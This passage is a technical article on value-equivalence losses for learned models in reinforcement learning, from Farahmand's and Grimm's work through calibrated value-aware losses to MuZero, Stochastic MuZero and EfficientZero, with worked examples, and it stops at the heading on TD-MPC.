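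Suppose an action moves a cart to position 0 or position 10 with equal chance, and the model always predicts position 5. Turning the predicted distribution into the true one requires moving half of the probability 5 units to the left and half 5 units to the right, so the Wasserstein distance between them is 5. If the value function is $v(s) = s$, the model's error has no effect on the average value, which is 5 in both cases. If it is $v(s) = |s - 5|$, the true average is 5 and the predicted average is 0. Both functions are 1-Lipschitz, and the second is a worst case because its gap of 5 equals the Wasserstein distance, the largest gap any 1-Lipschitz function can have.

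The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is zero only if they are identical. A model that reaches zero loss against all 1-Lipschitz functions therefore predicts the exact distribution of next states, as a perfect maximum-likelihood model does. It cannot leave out details of the transition dynamics, which value equivalence was meant to allow.

The two losses still differ for imperfect models. A model that places the cart 0.1 units from its true position has a Wasserstein loss of 0.1, but its maximum-likelihood loss is infinite if it gives the true position zero probability. The Wasserstein loss may be better for training a model that is too small to be exact, since nearby states usually have similar values.

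The designer also chooses the distance. In the two-room example, the model that swaps rooms K and G has a loss of 1 at the start if the rooms are one unit apart. If the designer sets the distance between them to zero, every function in the class must assign both rooms the same value, so the swap produces no loss. But the designer then has to know in advance which states are interchangeable.

### Following the current value estimate

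Farahmand's iterative version avoids the worst case by using the functions that the planner actually produces. It assumes that the agent plans by value iteration, which repeatedly computes new action values from the old ones:

$$q_{k+1}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v_k(s'), \qquad v_k(s) = \max_a q_k(s,a)$$

At step $k$, the transition probabilities enter only through the average of one function, $v_k$. A model that gets this average right produces exactly the same $q_{k+1}$ as the environment, even if it is wrong about every other function. The agent already has $v_k$, so it can train the model on that function alone:

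$$\tilde p_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\tilde p \in \mathcal{M}}\ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( v_k(s'_i) - \sum_{s'} \tilde p(s' \mid s_i, a_i)\, v_k(s') \Big)^2$$

where $(s_i, a_i, s'_i)$ are the recorded transitions. This is ordinary regression. The model's average has to match the observed values $v_k(s'_i)$, which scatter around the true average. One observed next state per transition is enough, because the constant that minimises the expected squared difference from a random quantity is its mean.

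The agent then uses the new model to compute $q_{k+1}$, switches to the policy that takes the highest-valued action, collects more transitions and starts again. It needs no function class to train the model, but it must retrain the model whenever the value estimate changes, because a model fitted to $v_3$ may be badly wrong for $v_4$.

Farahmand proves two bounds. In the first, which covers a single round of training, the model's squared error on $v_k$ is at most that of the best available model plus a term that shrinks as data accumulate. The bound does not multiply the best model's error by a constant, so with unlimited data the agent finds the best model in $\mathcal{M}$ for $v_k$.

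The second bound, which concerns the final policy, depends on how well $\mathcal{M}$ can handle each function separately, so a different model can be used for each. The worst-case loss requires one model to handle all of them at once, which is harder when the models are small. The second bound is still a weak guarantee, because it multiplies the errors by $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is about 20,000 with a discount of 0.99, and by a coefficient that measures how far later policies may take the agent from the recorded data. This coefficient is infinite if a policy can reach states that the data never cover. The paper contains no experiments and leaves the comparison with conventional training to future work.

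### A loss over chosen policies and functions

Grimm and colleagues turned their definition of value equivalence into a loss by adding up the differences between the two Bellman updates:

$$\ell_{\Pi,\mathcal{V}}(\tilde m) = \sum_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \big\lVert \mathcal{T}_\pi v - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \big\rVert$$

The sum replaces the maximum of the 2017 loss, so training does not have to search for the worst function. The loss penalises the same errors as Farahmand's iterative loss if $\Pi$ contains the policies that always take the same action, $\mathcal{V}$ contains only the current value estimate, and the agent knows the rewards.

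To compute this loss, the designer has to choose both sets, and the agent needs transitions from every policy in $\Pi$. Those transitions are easy to get for policies that repeat one action, because the agent can sort any recorded transitions by action. The version for sampled data averages $r + \gamma v(s')$ over all recorded visits to a state and then compares this average with the model's update. That works in a small environment where the agent returns to each state many times, but in a continuous environment the agent may never visit the same state twice.

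If the available models are too simple to be exact, maximum likelihood and value equivalence can lead to different decisions. Grimm and colleagues show this in an environment with three states and two actions. The agent earns a reward of 1 each time it enters state 1. From states 2 and 3, it always moves to state 1. In state 1, it chooses between actions $a$ and $b$, which lead to the three states with different probabilities. The model must give states 1 and 3 equal probability after either action, so it has one free parameter per action. The function used for value equivalence is 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere.

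| Chance of moving from state 1 to states 1, 2 and 3 | Action $a$ | Action $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Maximum-likelihood model | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Model trained for value equivalence | 0.5, 0.0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

The best action is $a$, because it returns to state 1 most often. The maximum-likelihood model gets the probability of state 2 exactly right, but as a result it gives half the true probability of staying in state 1 under $a$, so the agent chooses $b$. With a discount of 0.9, this choice lowers the value of state 1 from about 7.1 to about 6.1. The model trained for value equivalence is also inexact, but it leads the agent to choose $a$. It gives zero probability to a transition that happens 40% of the time, so its maximum-likelihood loss is infinite.

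### The 2020 experiments

Grimm and colleagues tested the loss in three environments. The first was a version of Four Rooms with 68 squares, in which moves succeed 90% of the time. The second was catch, which has 250 states and in which the agent moves a paddle to intercept a falling ball. The third was cart-pole, whose states are continuous.

In each experiment, a policy that chose actions at random collected a million transitions. The team trained one model on them by maximum likelihood and another with the value-equivalence loss, planned with each, and measured how well the resulting policies did in the real environment. Both kinds of model learned the rewards in the same way, so any difference in performance came from the learned transitions.

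The team limited the rank of the models to see what happens when a model is too small. In Four Rooms and catch, the transition matrix for each action was the product of a matrix with $k$ columns and a matrix with $k$ rows. In effect, each state leads to one of $k$ clusters, and the cluster alone determines the probabilities of the next state. For Four Rooms with $k = 10$, the two matrices together have 1,360 entries, while a full transition matrix has 4,624. In cart-pole, the models were neural networks with a similar limit on the matrices between their layers.

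The set $\Pi$ always contained one policy per action, and the team tried different choices of $\mathcal{V}$. For Four Rooms and catch, they first used the true value functions of randomly generated policies. Over 30 runs, the models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than the maximum-likelihood models in every comparison the paper's main text shows, and the gap was largest under the tightest rank limits. This fits the argument that a small model can capture only part of the environment, so it matters which part. But the team computed the true value functions from the environment, so these models were trained with information that a learning agent would not have.

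A second set of experiments removed that advantage by using functions the agent could represent. In catch, the agent grouped similar states and gave each group a single value, and $\mathcal{V}$ contained one function per group. In cart-pole, $\mathcal{V}$ contained randomly initialised neural networks of the kind the agent used for its values. A fixed set of these networks had to be large to work well, so the team instead drew five new ones at every training step. The value-equivalence loss again performed better in most comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin.

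The cart-pole result provides little evidence about environments with random transitions, because cart-pole is deterministic. The network predicted a single next state, and the conventional loss was the squared error of that prediction. The experiments also collected all their data with a random policy. This works in small environments but not in ones where the agent must act well to reach the interesting states.

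### One family of losses

Later agents work with large or continuous state spaces, and they train the model on short stretches of real experience. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, describe many of their losses with one formula. The agent takes a recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards, starts the model in the first state $s_0$ and applies it $m$ times with the recorded actions. This gives a predicted state $\tilde s_m$, whose estimated value the loss compares with a target from the real sequence:

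$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{m,b} = \Big( \hat v(\tilde s_m) - \big[\, r_m + \gamma r_{m+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{b-1} r_{m+b-1} + \gamma^b v_{\text{tar}}(s_{m+b}) \,\big] \Big)^2$$

The target consists of $b$ real rewards, starting from the real state $s_m$, and an estimate $v_{\text{tar}}$ of the value of everything after them. The estimate usually comes from an older copy of the value function, and training treats the whole target as fixed. If $b = 0$, the loss compares the value of the predicted state with the value of the real state.

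| Type of loss | Model steps $m$ | Reward steps $b$ | What it can train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative value-aware | 1 or more | 0 | The model |
| MuZero | 1 or more | 1 or more | The model and the value function |
| Model-free learning | 0 | 1 or more | The value function |

The agent needs only a recorded sequence of $m + b$ steps and its own value estimates, so the designer no longer has to choose a set of functions. TD-MPC, a family of agents for continuous control, uses the MuZero type of loss with $b = 1$.

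### Why sampling favours overconfident models

Farahmand's iterative loss uses the average value over all the next states the model predicts. This average usually takes too much computation for a large stochastic model, which gives a distribution over next states, so the agent draws a sample from the model instead. Voelcker and colleagues prove that sampling changes which model has the lowest loss.

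Suppose the next state has a value of 0 or 10 with equal probability. A perfect stochastic model also produces 0 or 10 with equal probability, but its samples are independent of what happens in the environment. The squared difference between the two values is 0 half the time and 100 otherwise, so the expected loss is 50. A model that always predicts a state worth 5 is off by 5 every time, so its expected loss is only 25.

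The general formula for $m = 1$ and $b = 0$ explains the difference. Write $\mu$ for the true average value of the next state and $\tilde\mu$ for the model's average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v(\tilde s) - v(s'))^2\big] = (\tilde\mu - \mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_{\tilde p}(v) + \mathrm{Var}_p(v)$$

The first term is the error that training should reduce. The last term comes from the randomness of the environment, and is 25 in the example for every model. The middle term comes from the randomness of the model's predictions. It adds 25 to the perfect model's loss and nothing to the loss of the model that always predicts 5.

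In this case the loss does no harm to planning with $v$, because both models have the correct average. But if no state is worth exactly 5 and the nearest is worth 6, a model that always predicts that state has an expected loss of $1 + 25 = 26$, still far below 50, even though its average is wrong. With one sample from the model, the loss is always lowest for a model that puts all its probability on states whose value is closest to the true average.

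Voelcker and colleagues call a loss calibrated if every model that minimises it also minimises the error of interest, here $(\tilde\mu - \mu)^2$. The sampled losses with $m \ge 1$ are uncalibrated for stochastic models. More data from the environment would not help, because the expected loss is also uncalibrated.

Averaging the values of $k$ samples from the model divides the middle term by $k$, which reduces the bias but never removes it. With four samples, the expected loss of the perfect model falls from 50 to 31.25, still above 26.

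### Subtracting the model's variance

The agent can remove the bias by estimating the extra term and subtracting it:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{CVAML}} = \Big( \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v(\tilde s_i) - v(s') \Big)^2 - \frac{1}{k}\, \widehat{\mathrm{Var}}_{\tilde p}(v)$$

Here $\tilde s_1, \dots, \tilde s_k$ are independent samples from the model, and $\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}_{\tilde p}(v)$ is an estimate of the variance of their values. The agent needs at least two samples to compute it.

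| Model | Average value | Expected loss, one sample | Expected loss after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 with equal chance (perfect) | 5 | 50 | 25 |
| Always 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Always 6 | 6 | 26 | 26 |

After the correction, the perfect model and the model that always predicts 5 have the same loss, as they should, since they are equivalent for this function. The model that always predicts 6 now has a higher loss than both.

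A similar bias has long affected methods that train a value function by directly minimising its Bellman error. In those methods the unwanted variance comes from the environment, and removing it requires two independent next states from the same state and action, which a real environment rarely provides. When the loss trains a model on its value predictions, the unwanted variance comes from the model, which the agent can sample as often as needed. Some losses for probabilistic prediction have a comparable safeguard. For example, the score that Brunzema and colleagues use for long rollouts contains a term that rewards spread between samples, which stops the predictions from collapsing to a single point.

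### A separate error in the learned values

MuZero-type losses also train the value function, which creates a second problem when the model is stochastic. Suppose a state leads to A or B with equal chance, and their true values are 0 and 10. Even a perfect model may sample A when the real sequence went to B. The loss then pulls the estimated value of A towards 10.

Since the sample and the real outcome are independent, A and B each have a target of 0 half the time and 10 the other half. The loss is lowest when both have an estimated value of 5. The agent would then have no basis for preferring an action that leads to B over one that leads to A.

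Subtracting the variance is not enough to solve this. The corrected loss requires only that the values of A and B average 5, so it is equally low for the correct values, for 5 and 5, and for 10 and 0. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss only to train the model, and training the value function with a standard method that updates each state towards a target computed from that state. A deterministic model, which always predicts the same next state for a given state and action, adds no variance of its own and has neither problem.

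### When a deterministic model is enough

Most agents that use these losses have deterministic models, even in random environments. Such models can't represent chance, but for a single step, value equivalence only requires the predicted state to have the right value.

Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, there is a deterministic model that predicts a state whose value equals the average value of the next state. The states must form a connected, bounded space with no gaps, and different states must have different encodings. The transition probabilities, the value function and the encoding must all be continuous. The average value of the next state lies between the lowest and highest values of any state, so some state has exactly this value because the value function is continuous and the space is connected.

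In the example, the model would predict a state worth 5. If the agent's value estimate changes, a different state may have the right value, and the model would then have to change too. The proof covers a single step and shows only that the model exists, not that training will find it. If the environment has a finite number of states, there may be no state with the right value.

Many agents also train the model with a self-prediction loss, which can conflict with the value-prediction loss. With a squared error, self-prediction pushes a deterministic model towards the average encoding of the next state, but the value of that average encoding generally differs from the average value. For example, if the encoding is 0 or 10 with equal chance and the value is its square, the average value is 50, while the value of the average encoding is 25. The two are guaranteed to match only if the value is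 a linear function of the encoding plus a constant.

Stochastic models therefore remain useful, and they are hard to avoid in some designs. Voelcker and colleagues mention agents that build their model on a pretrained language model, which produces its output by sampling.

### Tests on random problems

To test the theory, Voelcker and colleagues generated 1,000 small decision problems at random. Each had 50 states, and each state led to 10 possible successors. One parameter controlled how random the transitions were. The agent knew the true rewards and had to estimate the values of a fixed policy with a stochastic model of limited rank.

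When the transitions were almost deterministic, correcting the iterative value-aware loss made no difference. With more randomness, the corrected loss produced more accurate values than either the uncorrected loss or the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The MuZero-type loss did badly even on deterministic problems. The models were highly random at the start of training, which was enough to keep the agent from learning the correct values. This agrees with the analysis, in which the error depends on the model's randomness, not the environment's. Correcting the variance helped, but training still tended to get stuck on problems with little randomness.

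### Reports of instability, and the reply

These tests used small problems, and earlier attempts to combine value-aware losses with deep neural networks had been discouraging. A 2020 workshop paper by Lovatto and colleagues reported that the theoretical advantages did not appear in practice. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which has the same first author as the 2025 paper, also tried to explain why the losses had not helped.

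A loss based only on values is low for any predicted state whose estimated value matches the target. Early in training the estimates are poor, especially for states far from the recorded data, so a model can reach a low loss by predicting such a state.

The 2022 paper proposes a compromise that keeps the usual squared error between the predicted and observed next state, but weights it by the gradient of the value function, which measures how much the value changes with a small change in each part of the state. Suppose the value changes by 10 for each unit of one coordinate and by 0.1 for each unit of another. An error of 0.1 in the first coordinate changes the value by 1, while an error ten times as large in the second changes it by 0.1. PAIR Lab, the Toronto research group behind the method, likewise notes in its summary that a small error in the state can cause a large error in the value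 where the value function is steep. The weighted loss penalises errors in the first coordinate more heavily, but it still trains the model to predict the observed state.

Voelcker and colleagues reply that the earlier studies did not use current model designs. They tested the losses on seven difficult control tasks, three with a simulated humanoid and four with a simulated dog. The agents used a latent state, a self-prediction loss and a search procedure like TD-MPC's, and the model predicted one step ahead.

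On the humanoid tasks, correcting the MuZero-type loss for a stochastic model clearly improved the results, while correcting the iterative loss had a smaller effect. Neither correction mattered much on the dog tasks. Correcting the iterative loss made the model's predictions more varied, as intended, but hardly changed the value-aware error. The team suspects that most of the benefit on the humanoid tasks came from better value learning rather than a better model.

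Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, although the simulator is deterministic, possibly because their randomness makes it harder for the agent to exploit errors in the model. On the humanoid tasks, a deterministic model with the iterative loss did best overall. In general, the iterative loss did at least as well as the MuZero-type loss, so the experiments do not support the view that the iterative loss is inherently unstable.

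The experiments do not show that the value-aware loss is sufficient by itself either. Without the self-prediction loss, training with the iterative loss remained stable, but the agents failed completely on the humanoid tasks and struggled on the dog tasks. With self-prediction but no value-aware loss, the agents also failed on the humanoid tasks.

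## How MuZero and its successors build and use such models

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, is the best-known agent that trains its model on value predictions. The model predicts only rewards, values and the moves that MuZero's search will select. MuZero equalled AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier game-playing program, at Go, chess and shogi, even though it had to learn from play without the rules that AlphaZero was given.

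### Forerunners

In 2016 and 2017, four systems trained a model by checking the results of planning with it. They differ in which results they checked.

Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) built value iteration into a neural network in *Value Iteration Networks*. For a navigation task, the network turns a picture of the map into a reward for each square. It then repeatedly updates each square's value from those of its neighbours, and a final layer turns the values around the agent into a choice of action. The network learns either by imitating an expert's choices or by reinforcement learning. Its internal rewards and transitions may therefore be wrong, as long as planning with them still leads to good actions.

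*The Predictron* (Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2016) introduced a model that has no actions, so it can only evaluate behaviour that is already fixed. The model encodes the input as an internal state, rolls that state forward, and adds up the predicted rewards and the value of the last state. Training moves this total towards the return from the real environment. Only the total has to be right, so one step of the model need not correspond to one step of real time. In a maze experiment, a single model step often covered several moves.

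Silver and colleagues also wanted a model that would work for more than one reward, so they trained it on many invented rewards. In a simulated game of pool, it predicted 280 value functions, one for each combination of 14 events, four balls and five discount factors.

Oh, Singh and Lee (2017), in *Value Prediction Network*, added actions and tied each model step to a real one. Their agent chooses among options, which are courses of action that can last several time steps. During training, it replays a recorded sequence of options in the model and, after each one, compares the predicted reward, duration and value with targets from the recording. In a navigation task, this agent handled randomness better than a similar agent that predicted observations.

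*TreeQN and ATreeC* (Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) introduced TreeQN, which builds the search into the network. TreeQN expands every action sequence to a fixed depth and combines the predicted rewards and values into one action value. Training matches that action value to a target built from several real rewards and a later value estimate. Farquhar and colleagues also tried training the predictions inside the tree to match real experience. Matching predicted rewards to observed ones improved the results, but matching predicted latent states to the encodings of later observations did not.

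### MuZero's three functions

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, name the Value Prediction Network as perhaps the closest precursor of MuZero. MuZero adds a predicted policy and a stronger search. It consists of three neural networks:

- the representation function $h$ turns the observations so far into a latent state, $\tilde s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t)$;
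- the dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and an action and returns a reward and the next latent state, $(\hat r^k, \tilde s^{k+1}) = g(\tilde s^k, a_{t+k})$;
- the prediction function $f$ takes a latent state and returns a policy and a value, $(\hat\pi^k, \hat v^k) = f(\tilde s^k)$.

The superscript counts steps inside the model, and the subscript counts real time. In Atari, $h$ receives the last 32 frames and 32 actions and compresses about 885,000 colour values into 9,216 numbers. In chess, it receives the last 100 positions because some draws depend on earlier moves. The dynamics function is deterministic, so the same latent state and action always give the same result.

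### One step of the search

Before each move, MuZero runs Monte Carlo tree search inside the model. Every node of the tree is a latent state, and the root encodes the present situation. For each action $a$ in each node $s$, the search records how often it has tried the action, $N(s,a)$, and the average return that followed. It also stores $P(s,a)$, the action's probability under the policy that $f$ predicted for that node.

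The search consists of many simulations. Each one starts at the root and, at every node, takes the action with the highest score:

$$\bar Q(s,a) + w\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}, \qquad w = 1.25 + \ln\left(1 + \frac{N(s) + 1}{19{,}652}\right)$$

Here $N(s)$ is the total number of visits to the node's actions, and $\bar Q$ is the average return, rescaled so that the lowest average in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The second term is large for actions with a high predicted probability but few visits. The factor $w$ stays close to 1.25 unless a node has thousands of visits.

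Suppose the root has two actions and the averages in the tree range from 4.1 to 5.1:

| Action | Visits | Predicted probability | Average return | Rescaled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 8 | 0.6 | 4.7 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| Right | 1 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 1.15 |

The simulation goes right, although left has the higher average. It reaches the latent state stored on the first visit and takes an untried action there. It then calls the dynamics function once to get a reward and a new latent state, and the prediction function once to get that state's policy and value.

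If the predicted rewards are 0 for the first move and 1 for the second, the new state's value is 5, and the discount is 0.9, then the simulation's return is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 + 0.81 \times 5 = 4.95$. The average for going right rises from 4.5 to 4.725, and its count rises to 2.

MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each action's probability in the search policy is its share of the visits at the root, and the search value is the average return at the root. The agent samples its move from the search policy.

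AlphaZero used the rules of the game inside its search tree to compute the next position, exclude illegal moves and stop at the end of the game. MuZero checks for legal moves only at the root. Deeper in the tree, it can consider illegal moves, but these never occur in the recorded games, so the predicted policy soon gives them almost no probability. The search can also continue past the end of a game, so training treats the end as a state that never changes.

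### One training segment

During training, MuZero picks a point $t$ in a stored game and retrieves the next $K = 5$ actions the agent played. It encodes the observations up to $t$, applies the dynamics function $K$ times with those actions, and compares the predictions at each step with three targets.

The reward target is the reward the agent received. The policy target is the search policy from the time of play, $\pi_{t+k}$. The value target adds $n$ real rewards to the search value $\nu$ at the point where they end:

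$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

In Atari, $n$ is 10. In board games, the target is the final result. The complete loss is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[ \ell^v(G_{t+k}, \hat v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, \hat\pi^k) \Big] + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \ell^r(r_{t+k}, \hat r^k) + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\ell^v$, $\ell^p$ and $\ell^r$ measure the errors in value, policy and reward. The last term keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small.

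Suppose a short segment has $K = 2$, $n = 3$ and a discount of 0.9. The first action earned nothing, the second earned 1, and the next three earned nothing. The search gave a value of 5 to each position where the real rewards in a value target end.

| Step $k$ | Where the latent state comes from | Reward target | Value target | Policy target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Encoding of the real observations | 0 | 4.545 | Search policy at $t$ |
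| 1 | Step 0 and the first action | 1 | 4.645 | Search policy at $t+1$ |
| 2 | Step 1 and the second action | none | 3.645 | Search policy at $t+2$ |

Training adjusts all three functions together by backpropagating prediction errors. An error in the value predicted at step 2, for example, passes back through the prediction function, both applications of the dynamics function and the encoding at step 0. These errors are the only training signal the dynamics function receives about the next latent state.

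No term in this loss compares a latent state with an observation. MuZero has no decoder, and $\tilde s^1$ does not have to resemble the encoding of what the agent saw at $t+1$. Later observations affect the loss only through the targets, which depend on the searches the agent ran from those observations during play. Schrittwieser and colleagues present this as an advantage because the latent states are "free to represent state in whatever way is relevant" to the predictions. In the two-room example, rooms K and G could share one latent state as long as the search selects the same actions in both.

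The policy target adds a requirement beyond value equivalence. If two positions have the same value but the search recommends different moves in them, the model must give them different latent states to predict both policies.

### Fresh targets for old games

Stored search results become outdated as the agent improves. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze returns to old games and repeats the search with the latest network, keeping the recorded actions and rewards. The new search policies serve as targets in 80% of updates. For the value target, a recent copy of the network estimates the value of the position where the sum of recorded rewards stops. This lets the agent train on each stored position about twice, while the standard version trains on one in ten.

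Researchers usually report Atari scores on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. With 200 million frames per game, Reanalyze reached a median of 731%, compared with 431% for the best earlier method using the same amount of data. The standard version of MuZero, with 20 billion frames, reached 2,041%. The previous record was 1,921%, set by the model-free agent R2D2 with almost twice as many frames.

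Search contributes to these results by choosing moves and supplying training targets. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the search and trained the same network with Q-learning, a model-free method. It learned more slowly and levelled off at a much lower score. A fully trained MuZero still played Atari well when it took its moves straight from the predicted policy. More search during play improved its Atari scores only slightly, and the gains stopped at about 100 simulations. In Go, the gains continued up to searches a hundred times longer than those used in training. The team suggests that the difference arises because the Atari models are less accurate.

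### Why this loss leads towards proper value equivalence

MuZero's loss never mentions Bellman operators, but Grimm and colleagues connect the two in *Proper Value Equivalence*. They first simplify the loss. They leave out the policy term, use squared errors throughout, and assume that the search value equals the agent's own value estimate $v$:

$$\ell(s_t) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[ \big(G_{t+k} - v(\tilde s^k)\big)^2 + \big(r_{t+k} - \hat r(\tilde s^k)\big)^2 \Big]$$

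Let $\pi$ be the policy that produced the data. The aim is to show that, for some constant $C$,

$$\big\lVert v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi^K v_\pi \big\rVert^2 \ \le\ C\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(S_t)\big]$$

where the average on the right and the norm on the left both weight states by how often $\pi$ visits them. The left side is zero if $K$ updates in the model leave the true value function unchanged, which is what proper value equivalence requires for $\pi$.

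The first step replaces individual outcomes with averages. The expected squared difference between two random quantities is never smaller than the squared difference between their averages, so the loss is at least as large as the sum of the squared average errors. The proof uses the following errors, each a root mean square over the visited states:

- $\delta_0 = \lVert \mathcal T_\pi^n v - v \rVert$ measures how far the value estimate is from agreeing with real returns;
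- $\delta_K$ is the difference between the average value target $K$ real steps ahead and the average value estimate after $K$ steps in the model;
- $\rho_k$ is the difference between the average reward $k$ steps ahead in the environment and in the model.

Keeping only the first and last of the value terms gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] \ \ge\ \delta_0^2 + \delta_K^2 + \sum_{k=0}^{K} \rho_k^2$$

The second step bounds the proper value-equivalence error by the same quantities. The error concerns the true value function $v_\pi$, but training uses the estimate $v$, so the proof has to replace one with the other. The cost depends on the distance between them, which is at most $\delta_0 / (1 - \gamma^n)$, because each real Bellman update shrinks that distance by at least the factor $\gamma$. The result is

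$$\lVert v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi^K v_\pi \rVert \ \le\ a\,\delta_0 + \delta_K + \sum_{k=0}^{K} \rho_k$$

$$\text{with}\quad a = \frac{\gamma^K (g + \gamma^n)}{1 - \gamma^n}$$

Squaring both sides and comparing them with the first step completes the proof, with $C = a(a + K + 2)$ whenever $a$ is at least 1.

Grimm and colleagues assume that the value estimate's largest error in any state is less than $g$ times its average error (a root mean square over visited states). They make this assumption because a wrong model may lead from common states to states that the policy rarely visits, where the estimate could be far off without affecting the average error.

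The constant $C$ is large. The average error can't exceed the largest error, so $g$ is at least 1. With MuZero's Atari settings (a discount of 0.997, $n = 10$ and $K = 5$), $C$ is therefore at least about 4,800. If the value error occurs only in a state that the policy visits once in 10,000 steps, $g$ exceeds 100 and $C$ is more than 11 million.

In an environment with chance, the random variation discussed in the previous section also keeps the loss above zero. We can therefore use the argument to explain what MuZero's training favours, but we can infer little from it about how accurate a particular trained model will be.

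The result also covers only the policy that produced the data, while the guarantee of optimal planning requires covering all deterministic policies. In the example with the hall and the vault, an agent that always goes left never records what happens on the right, so a model that omits the way into the vault can have zero loss. MuZero samples its moves from the search policy and adds noise during training, which makes such complete gaps less likely. But even if the agent sometimes goes right, the bound applies only to the value of that mixed behaviour.

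### A test with past policies

One way to cover more policies is to keep the ones the agent has already used. Grimm and colleagues modified MuZero to save, at regular intervals, the parts of the network that compute the policy and the value from a latent state, keeping up to 128 copies. They added a loss that compared the stored value functions' outputs on the model's predicted latent states with the returns that the stored policies would have earned. The recorded rewards came from the current policy, so the agent estimated those returns using V-trace, a standard correction.

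They compared this version with an unmodified one on 57 Atari games, with 500 million frames and three runs per game. Neither version reused old games. The version with past policies reached a higher median score, and a test across all games gave $p = 0.044$. Its average score was higher in 32 games, lower in 21 and the same in four. On Seaquest it rose from about 27,500 to 141,700, while on James Bond it fell from about 23,500 to 13,700.

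This result supports the theory only modestly, because three runs per game leave a lot of noise and the $p$-value of 0.044 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The extra loss also gives the model more to predict, which could help for reasons unrelated to value equivalence. Grimm and colleagues note that the store of old games in the standard MuZero may already provide some of the same benefit.

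### Chance in the search tree

A deterministic model can lead a search to choose the worse action when the agent can react to chance. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.8 or have a coin tossed. If it chooses the toss, it sees the result before betting on heads or tails. A correct bet pays 1. Ignoring the discount, the toss is worth 1, because the agent can always bet correctly. But a deterministic model has only one latent state after the toss. If the bets in the training data were random, either bet earns 0.5 on average from that state, so the search chooses the 0.8.

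*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou et al., 2022) solves this with Stochastic MuZero. Its model splits each step in two. The action leads to an afterstate, which represents the situation before the chance outcome occurs, and the chance outcome then leads to the next state. The search tree alternates between decision nodes, where the search selects an action with MuZero's formula, and chance nodes, where it draws an outcome from learned probabilities. In the example, heads and tails become separate branches with a correct bet in each, and the toss gets its true value of 1.

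*Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021) had already used a similar search, with a learned set of discrete codes representing the possible effects of an action. In a form of chess that treats the opponent's moves as chance, its method clearly outperformed a version of MuZero trained on recorded games.

Stochastic MuZero matched or exceeded the best earlier results in backgammon and the number puzzle 2048, and played Go as well as MuZero. Hecate He (2022) reports on the news site Synced that it also did at least as well as methods that had a perfect simulator of the random events.

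Stochastic MuZero is trained to predict which chance outcome will occur, as well as the rewards, values and policies that MuZero predicts. An encoder identifies the outcome from the next real observation. The model does not reconstruct that observation, so the outcome codes need to distinguish only events that help the other predictions.

### EfficientZero and learning from little data

MuZero needs a lot of experience. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested it on a benchmark of 26 Atari games that allows about two hours of play per game. Its mean score was 56% of human level, and its median was 23%. They argue that MuZero's targets contain too little information to train a model, because the reward is a single number that is often zero, the values depend on the agent's own early estimates, and the policies come from a search with an unfinished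 model.

EfficientZero makes three changes to MuZero. The most important is a self-prediction loss. After each of five steps in the model, training moves the predicted latent state closer to the encoding of the real observation at that time. This gives the model hundreds of numbers to match at each step, compared with two from the reward and value. The earlier test with TreeQN had found no benefit from a similar loss, but in EfficientZero, removing it lowered the scores more than removing either of the other two changes.

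EfficientZero's second change is to predict the running total of discounted rewards since the start of the rollout, which Ye and colleagues call the value prefix, instead of predicting each reward separately. When a player in Pong is about to miss the ball, the lost point is easy to predict, but the exact frame is hard. With separate predictions, an error of one frame counts as two wrong rewards. On a fixed set of Pong data, the value-prefix model fitted the training examples less closely than a model that predicted each reward separately, but it was more accurate on new examples.

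The third change corrects value targets from old data. The real rewards in such a target reflect what an older, usually worse policy did. EfficientZero uses fewer of them the older the recording is, and replaces the rest with the value from a new search:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{l-1} r_{t+l-1} + \gamma^l \nu^{\text{new}}_{t+l}, \qquad l \le n$$

In the game Up'n Down, the correction reduced the average error of the value targets from 0.657 to 0.569. The new search relies on the learned model, so the correction replaces some of the error from outdated behaviour with error from the model.

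With all three changes, the mean score rose to 194% and the median to 109%. EfficientZero was the first agent to exceed the human tester's level on this benchmark by both measures. Its value prefix and corrected targets still concern only rewards and values, but its self-prediction loss ties the latent state to later observations, a constraint that MuZero omits by design.

### TD-MPC and continuous control

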